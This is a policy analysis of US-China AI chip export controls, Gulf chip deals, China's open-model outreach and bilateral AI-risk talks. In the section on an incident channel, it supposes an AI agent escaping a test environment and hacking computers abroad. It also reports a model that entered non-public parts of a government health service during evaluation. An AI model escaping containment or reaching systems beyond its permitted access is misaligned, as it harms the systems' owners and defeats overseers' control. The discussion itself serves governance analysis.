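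On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. If the tariff applied to the full value, those sales brought the government about $600 million. Kress gave no reason for the halt. According to 星島日報's *貝森特重申H200為芯片出口上限* (2026), Bessent said the government had not asked for the halt and that he expected no change in policy.

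In an interview on 20 November, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He explained the weak sales by saying there had been "a paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build up their own industry. That is true of completed orders but misleading about demand, because Chinese companies wanted American chips badly and their government was rationing the best ones. On the unofficial market in mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that needed no US licence, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

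### Rented compute

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. This gave them access to newer chips than the H200. The arrangement attracted attention in November 2026, when Huang resigned amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms. Bessent publicly accused Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's chips from China.

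A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November, the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that computing power is significant when the chips serving those companies have a combined score of more than 12 million. BIS calculates each chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, whereas large AI companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

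Operators cannot escape the limit by splitting work between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. It also covers chips that a centre bought for another purpose and later turned over to Chinese customers. Centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also tightened controls on chip exports to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, over fears that dealers there were passing chips to China.

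Unusually, the BIS (2026) press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who negotiates the trade truce with Beijing, therefore had a large part in writing a security control aimed at China. His involvement might prevent another surprise like the Huawei warning that upset the Geneva agreement, but it also lets a department with a trade deal to protect decide what is too dangerous to sell.

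### What each side gave and can take back

Each side received what the other gave. The table omits illegally traded goods and any private promises officials made.

| Exchange | United States gave | China gave | What they can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | Withdrew the recent curbs on chip-design software, ethane and other goods | Resumed rare-earth and magnet exports to civilian manufacturers | Either side can restrict new shipments within days |
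| H20, July to August 2025 | Promised licences, for 15% of the revenue | Nothing that it acknowledges | Washington can refuse new licences but cannot recall chips |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the Affiliates Rule and measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended its October export controls and port fees; promised to buy soybeans | The suspensions end on 10 January 2027 unless both renew them |
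| H200, December 2025 to November 2026 | Approved most-wanted chips case by case, for a 25% tariff | No published concession; let in a small number of chips | Washington can refuse licences, and Beijing can refuse imports |

Neither government has given up its main source of leverage. The United States still withholds Blackwell chips and chip-making equipment, and China still requires licences for the rare earths it restricted in April 2025. They have mostly traded temporary pauses in other measures. The truce is anxious, but the short pauses reduce the commitment problem, because neither side has to trust the other for more than a few months and each can retaliate quickly if the other cheats. A permanent deal would require more trust than either has shown. Bessent said in September that the two sides were exploring one, and left open whether they would reach it before January.

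China has an advantage in this kind of repeated bargaining because of the goods each side supplies. A chip works for years after delivery, so a buyer who has stocked up can survive a cut-off for some time, whereas factories need a constant supply of new magnets to keep building cars and missiles. As long as the United States lacks other suppliers, China therefore keeps its leverage after each shipment.

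### The case against trading security controls

Most critics of the 2025 bargains argue from the purpose of security controls. If a chip would help the Chinese military, allowing its sale in exchange for magnets accepts that harm for a commercial benefit, and if it would not, the government should not have restricted it on security grounds. The Netherlands and Japan, both US allies, gave up sales of chip-making equipment partly because Washington told them the danger was real, and they will be slower to do so again if they think Washington may trade the controls away.

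A government that is willing to bargain over its export controls also encourages the other side to ask for more. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, wrote after the London talks that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls", and that China and others would keep pushing. The next six months fit his prediction well. The controls that Washington withdrew in London were a few weeks old and mostly unimportant, but it then allowed exports of the H20 chip in July and the far stronger H200 in December. Just Security also mentions reports that the administration froze new controls before a round of talks in Stockholm to avoid disrupting them. Holding back new controls may be the largest concession, but it is very hard to see from outside because governments don't publish lists of the rules they decide not to write.

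The prediction fits 2026 less well. The administration did not release Blackwell chips, and it closed the rental route on the day the presidents met, so a country can evidently trade some controls without going on to trade all of them. The H200 decision also does not show that Chinese pressure worked, because Huang had been lobbying for the same thing.

There is also a security argument for bargaining with chips. American weapons contain Chinese rare earths, so an administration that refuses on principle to discuss chips may have to accept fewer missiles, at least until it can find another source of samarium. A defence planner could reasonably prefer to sell some second-rank chips. The argument would be stronger if the bargains had secured those metals, but China made no commitment on military rare earths in London, and none of the later exchanges is known to have produced one.

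A compromise proposed in Just Security would have Washington say which controls it will never negotiate away, and look for concessions among old restrictions on goods that China can already get elsewhere. This would reassure allies but make the remaining controls less useful in bargaining. Once a government has announced that a control exists only for leverage, its opponent can wait for the affected exporters to get it lifted. And lifting restrictions on goods that China can get elsewhere would not secure many magnets in return.

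### Do sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales want China to keep building its AI on American products. Developers write software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers lose revenue and feedback that would help them improve, while Nvidia earns money to develop its next generation of chips. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). He argued in Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* that China was perfectly able to build its own chips and that the United States should keep it relying on American ones. Bessent worried about Huawei exporting its systems around the world. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice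 to the United States.

This is largely right about Chinese companies. They pay triple prices for H200 servers, use intermediaries to get them, and order weaker Nvidia products by the million. Nothing in their behaviour suggests that they prefer Chinese chips for their most demanding work.

The plan fails because chip sales can create dependence only if the Chinese government allows them, and it can see the risk. Lutnick had said on television that the chips were meant to be addictive, and American officials had just shown how quickly they could cut off a supply. According to a July 2026 report cited by Reuters, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Washington had licensed. Beijing would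 use American chips where it had no good substitute and reserve the rest of the market for its own industry.

American policy was also inconsistent. Renting out computing power creates more dependence than selling chips, because the owner can switch it off at any time. A government that mainly wanted leverage would encourage Chinese companies to rent and be reluctant to sell to them. In November 2026 Washington restricted renting but kept offering the H200 for sale. This was sensible in one respect, because the rented chips were better. But it means the administration was trying to limit what Chinese laboratories could do, while making them dependent would require letting them do a lot on American machines.

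### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

Huang and others have argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. A country that can buy the best chips has little reason to spend heavily on worse ones. Chinese technology companies used to prefer Nvidia, but the controls gave them all a reason to help a domestic supplier succeed. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. If China catches up, the United States will have lost both sales and leverage, and will face a new competitor in other countries.

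Beijing's treatment of the H200 partly supports this. To protect its chipmakers, it turned away chips that its own companies wanted while they were short of computing power. It probably would not have done so if it had expected to be able to buy freely for the next ten years. But the same episode counts against the proposed remedy. China continued its drive for self-sufficiency even after Washington relaxed its controls, since a buyer that has learned it may be cut off still knows this when sales resume.

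China's capacity to make its own AI chips is also still limited. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS approved more than four times as many for sale to China in the first months of 2026, and Reuters reports that individual Chinese chips still could not match the H200. Bessent puts China "many years behind". He and Kessler were both defending American policy, so their estimates may be low, but prices on the unofficial market also suggest that China is behind. Restrictions on chips give China a reason to build its own, but the controls on chipmaking equipment slow that effort, which helps explain the gap. Four years of evidence cannot show which effect will prove stronger over time, because new chip factories and the tools inside them take longer than that to develop.

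The same logic applies to rare earths. CSIS's *London Calling* observes that each use of such leverage gives the other side more reason to end its dependence. China's licensing rules have made American mines and magnet factories worth building, just as American chip rules made Huawei's chips worth developing. But mining and refining also take a long time to develop, and much of the expertise is in China. If the United States needs longer to replace Chinese magnets than China needs to replace American chips, leverage will shift towards Beijing, and an American negotiator who expects this has a reason to settle early.

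## Chips and models offered to other countries

The United States wants to hold China back, but it sees most other countries as customers or possible allies. It has offered them AI chips in return for investment, security promises and political support. It made its largest offers to Gulf states. In 2025 it approved small shipments to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and in July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for approved users in the UAE. China has few chips to spare, so it offers models that anyone can download, places on training courses, and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai.

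### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide system for rationing AI chips that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were almost entirely barred. The remaining countries, from Poland to the UAE, each had a default limit of roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027, though companies that met strict security standards could get more. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the framework would also require a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer had already published them.

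Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Just before the 15 May deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The new administration objected that the tiers gave dozens of friendly countries second-class status.

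After the rule ended, older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But ending it made the chips more useful for bargaining, because a buyer that knows roughly what it will get under a published limit has little reason to offer more. Without a published limit, each order is open to negotiation, and no buyer can be sure that Washington will approve the next one.

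### What the Gulf states were promised and what they got

President Trump visited the Gulf that same week and announced several AI deals. Abu Dhabi would host a data-centre campus using 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that the UAE could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so the pledge deserves some scepticism.

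The first licences, in the autumn of 2025, covered only American companies with data centres in the UAE and left out G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company. On 19 November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that 35,000 chips would fill one 100-megawatt data centre, a fiftieth of the planned campus's capacity. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. SpaceDaily reported that Humain had announced a plan for up to 600,000 over three years.

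The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. In the Saudi talks, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*, the Americans ruled out Chinese equipment in the data centres and negotiated over where the chips would be stored and who could use them. American officials were also uneasy about G42's reported ties to Huawei. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior economic official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to a monitoring system that would let American officials check its machines for improper use.

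The Commerce Department also reportedly made investment a condition, approving the sales only after it pressed the UAE to fulfil its pledges. Just Security notes that the UAE's national security adviser had earlier bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the stake was exchanged for chips, but officials will find it hard to show that it wasn't when they decide licences one at a time and keep the terms private.

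Humain received its first shipment of Nvidia AI chips in December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The UAE received its first shipment in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) quotes the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, who announced the delivery but did not say how many chips it included.

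| | Announced | Approved | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UAE** | Up to 500,000 chips a year | 35,000 for G42, besides those for American companies; since July 2026, no licence needed for approved users | A first batch by May 2026, size undisclosed |
| **Saudi Arabia** | Up to 600,000 over three years | 35,000 for Humain | A first shipment in December 2025 |
| **Qatar** | Chips worth tens of billions of dollars | 300,000, in November 2026 | Too recent for any to be expected |

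### The UAE's promotion

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into an export category that mostly contains long-standing American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change partly to Emirati support for the American war against Iran. The UAE government and approved companies could now receive AI chips, satellites and some military goods without a licence. Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld lists G42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the approved companies. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other state in the Middle East, including Israel, had this status.

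Just Security calls the result "near-unfettered access" and says it is unclear what the United States got in return. The UAE had reportedly promised that American investors would come to own most of G42. It made no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia. According to the official announcement, the UAE committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive American technology and "reaffirmed" its earlier investment commitments. The limits on remote use by Chinese customers no longer applied, because they were part of the old export licences.

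Part of this criticism needs qualifying. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that only approved entities can get the chips, so Washington can still refuse to approve a company. The November rule on rented compute should also catch large-scale use by Chinese companies. But approving a buyer once gives Washington far fewer chances to ask for something in return than approving every order.

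The promotion might still have been worthwhile as a reward. Other governments now have evidence that supporting the United States in a war can bring better access to its technology, and they can cite it as a precedent. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had already described the 2025 approvals as a precedent for "compute diplomacy", and Just Security expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and others to ask for the UAE's terms.

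On 23 November 2026, Qatar made a deal with the US that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) calls a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership". The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported that the two governments also signed a memorandum, and that the documents cover critical minerals as well as AI. Of the 300,000 chips the US government approved for Qatar, up to 200,000 will go to data centres there that American companies own, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). A week after the deal, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, which is a company's sales plan rather than a government approval.

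Chips do not guarantee a working AI industry. Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres have raised costs there, and Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. Saudi Arabia's plans have also become more modest. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts were for an unnamed American customer.

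### The exports programme and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program is meant to sell American AI to many countries at once. Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages, which Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* describes as combining chips and servers, data systems, models, security software and cloud services. If the department designates a package, American officials will promote it abroad. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by July 2026, all still awaiting review.

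A country that buys only chips can run any model on them and hire anyone to maintain them. A package of chips, models and maintenance is more convenient, especially for a government with few engineers, but replacing one part may mean replacing several, which is much of why packages appeal to the US government.

Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025, deals with the supplies AI depends on, from minerals to finished chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine original members: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the UAE, Britain and Australia. India joined in February 2026. Ten more countries signed on 25 June, when The National (2026) put the total at 24. The European Commission signed for the EU the same day.

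Pax Silica appears to place light obligations on its members. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU committed to working with partners on AI and secure supply chains. Practical projects, such as one for members that ship AI goods through Panama, are just beginning. Members get a place in the American-led supply chain, and as suppliers they may help the United States withstand Chinese pressure over minerals.

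The June meeting also produced a separate declaration on AI policy. Nearly three dozen countries signed it, committing to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The United States was asking its partners to limit how they regulate AI at home. Some probably wanted light regulation anyway. The others had a short-term reason to sign, because they would gain closer ties with the main supplier of chips, but the promise could later make it awkward for them to regulate.

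### China's offer

Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download, adapt and run them without paying the developer. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for more open-source AI. He promised that over the next five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

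These promises are modest compared with 300,000 chips, but they are meant for different countries. Few poor states could pay for a large data centre or offer Washington investment on the Emirati scale, and a timely flood warning may be more useful to them than access to the best model. China also could not easily match the American offer, because its own companies are short of chips.

Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference. The number almost certainly comes from the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement China and 28 other countries signed the day before Xi's speech. If so, the "partnerships" are memberships of one organisation rather than separate deals over chips or models. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia,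 Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others, and counts ten African members. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

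WAICO is based in Shanghai and, under its agreement, is independent. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Standards can decide whose products a country finds easiest to buy. It is too early to tell whether the members will agree on any.

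In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that free models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while there are no cheap, open American alternatives. Schaefer thinks WAICO will appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. But China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful, and Schaefer wants a broader range of members before taking WAICO seriously.

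Downloaded weights are a weak means of coercion because China cannot recall them. Any leverage would have to come from later versions, technical support or the habits of local developers. That leverage could grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, which Schaefer says they might do because training is becoming more expensive and releasing powerful systems to everyone is dangerous. In the same forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some of these models. Beijing could then grant or refuse access to new Chinese models, as Washington does with chips.

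### What the recipients can bargain for

A buyer's bargaining power depends largely on its next-best option. If American chips are worth 10 to a country and the best substitute is worth 3, the country should be willing to accept conditions with drawbacks worth up to 7. If a Chinese supplier raises the substitute's value to 8, that limit falls to 2. American rules against Chinese equipment in the same data centre make it harder to use both suppliers, so they protect Washington's bargaining position as well as its secrets.

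Washington's fear of losing customers to its rival also gives other countries leverage. A seller that cares only about profit will let a difficult customer go, but a government that believes it is in a race may make large concessions to keep that customer. Third countries can benefit from this without threatening to switch. "We are not hedging," Otaiba said of the UAE's reliance on American technology, two months before the country got the licence-free access it had sought for years. It had money, energy and military support to offer instead. It has still kept some options open through its AI investment company, MGX, which has put more money into a data centre near Paris for Mistral, the leading French AI company.

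Few countries have so much to offer. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but even this has not given Europe much leverage. The Elcano Royal Institute attributes this partly to the lack of a common European policy on chips.

Recipients are also exposed if relations with the supplying country worsen. A country needs new generations of chips to keep up, and it cannot count on a data centre that a foreign company owns. If the owner withdraws, the buildings remain in Qatar or the UAE but may be of little use. A change of government in Washington could have the same effect as a quarrel. The Biden administration took months to design the diffusion rule, and its successor dropped it before most of it took effect. According to Just Security, the UAE's new status may prove equally vulnerable. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil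 Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described a commercial risk as well, when Huang's resignation unsettled Nvidia, on which the Gulf had bet heavily.

This is the best argument for domestic capacity. Very few countries could make advanced chips or train a frontier model, and an expensive national model would add little security if nobody chose it over a free one. A more realistic aim is to own enough computing power, and employ enough people who understand it, to keep hospitals and government offices running if a supplier withdraws. Published model weights make that cheaper, but a ministry that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware still depends on American exports.

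AI specialists may be harder to obtain than machines. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's and more than 90% of Israel's, and foreign workers can leave when a war begins. Some governments have another reason to build their own models. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan does not want to rely on models made in Beijing, so it is developing one from its own government data and in its own languages.

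## US-China talks on AI risk

The United States and China compete to supply AI to other countries, but they also talk to each other about its dangers. They have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they plan to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has published a signed agreement on AI, and officials have said little about how the warnings would work.

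### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while China sent diplomats from the foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America and Oceania. China could have sent others, since the head of the ministry's arms control department co-chaired its AI dialogue with Britain.

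Asia Society thinks a more serious weakness was that neither delegation represented institutions that had both the ability to test frontier models and authority over them. Without representatives from such institutions, negotiators can agree that dangerous models are a worry but not on how to recognise one. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

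In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The promise was fairly easy to make, since neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to accept inspections. It did not specify how far the people making that decision may rely on AI. A commander with ten minutes to judge whether a missile warning is real could make the final decision and still depend almost entirely on a program's assessment.

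The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. By September 2026, the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of development.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but did not mention AI.

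American officials did talk about AI elsewhere. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Trump said he and Xi had discussed "guardrails". Asia Society saw the lack of an American announcement as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks than Beijing. A simpler explanation is that the White House wrote its fact sheet for American workers and farmers, and a dialogue on AI would not increase their sales.

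Both governments had recent reasons to worry. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh suggest that Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to a limited group, changed the Trump administration's approach to the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before release, for classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities. In China, Xi had begun to warn of "technological loss of control", and a 2025 national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

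### Washington, September 2026

The first talks came about two months later than Bessent had forecast. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that they would be the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. But when Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September, the agenda also included tariffs and investment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, describes Bessent's proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty.

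Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House on 24 September, and this time both governments announced it, in almost the same words. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries are establishing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, will hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and have agreed to create a channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the forum the "AI Dialogue", puts the next exchange "in November 2026", and describes the channel as one for "AI incidents". The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

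The difference in names came from Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but Chinese officials went on writing "AI". This does no harm while the two governments only exchange views, but it could cause trouble if a later agreement required them to report "SI incidents". Most researchers use *superintelligence* for systems far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it did not have to report it.

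At the talks, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against one another, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). He was probably thinking partly of American export controls. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. But he said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

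Trump's support for a warning system is consistent with his opposition to guardrails, because a warning system requires nothing of American companies until something has gone wrong, whereas a guardrail might slow them down. But his position limits what the dialogue can achieve, because Chinese negotiators have little reason to offer restraint when he has already ruled it out for the United States.

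### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary listed none of these subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

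Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI's safety risks and says AI should always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, so Xi's general statement is consistent with Bessent's version but does not confirm it.

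Bessent also gave three versions of the commitment. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might cover only the order to begin a campaign, which no armed force leaves to a machine. He was speaking in a television interview, so his wording should not be read as closely as a draft treaty's, but there is no published text to check it against. He also changed his account of whether the H20 chip was part of a trade deal, which is another reason to treat his description with caution.

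It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a date for it, and neither government appears to have reported a separate session by early December. Yonhap had interpreted "next exchange" as the meeting between Trump and Xi. If that is right, the leaders' meeting fulfilled the two governments' promise, and the technical discussion that Bessent described has yet to begin.

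| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | No AI in the fact sheet; Bessent mentioned a protocol on non-state actors | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI | Announced by China |
| **Washington, September** | An "SI Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents | Announced by both, in separate lists |
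| **Shenzhen, November** | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must remain under human control | Described by Bessent in an interview |

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and begins to break into computers in several countries, including China. Chinese officials see an attack coming from the United States. If they believe the American government ordered it, they may retaliate. They could learn from a quick message that the attack is an accident, which systems the agent is targeting, and how to block it.

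Before that message can be sent, the company must notice the problem and tell its government, officials must decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and someone must be on duty to send the warning. On the receiving side, a person who understands the technology must read it and reach those who would decide on retaliation. The two governments have not said publicly how any of this would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, and EconoTimes found the same gaps in mid-November.

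Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance.

OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The IAPS definition would probably not require a warning in this case, because nobody was in danger. Yet a Chinese official would surely want to know that an American model had entered a foreign government's system during a test. A lower threshold would cover such cases, but it would also produce more warnings,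 each of which would reveal something about the sender's laboratories.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts tend to break down during political quarrels. The existing military telephone link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too long for a fast-moving cyberattack.

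Elmgren and Koh would keep the warning system voluntary and limit it to technical facts. Neither side would have to shut down a model or accept blame after a warning. That makes the system easier to agree on, but it also lets a government stay silent about an embarrassing incident. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger arrangement modeled on the regular talks that the two countries' armed forces hold about safety at sea. It would include shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures, and a joint review after each incident, where each side could ask why it had not heard sooner.

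The recipient might not believe even a prompt warning, because a government whose hackers had been caught could falsely claim that an AI agent had malfunctioned. This is the problem of private information that Fearon described. Regularly reporting small incidents accurately would help, because it would give a government a record to cite when it reports a large one. Technical details that the recipient can check on its own networks would help too.

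### The hotline comparison

Commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments agreed to create it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between them had taken hours to arrive. Their memorandum made each government responsible for keeping its end working and delivering messages promptly to its leader. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading to the area were only going to investigate. The AI channel is similarly meant to let one side explain an alarming event before the other draws the wrong conclusion.

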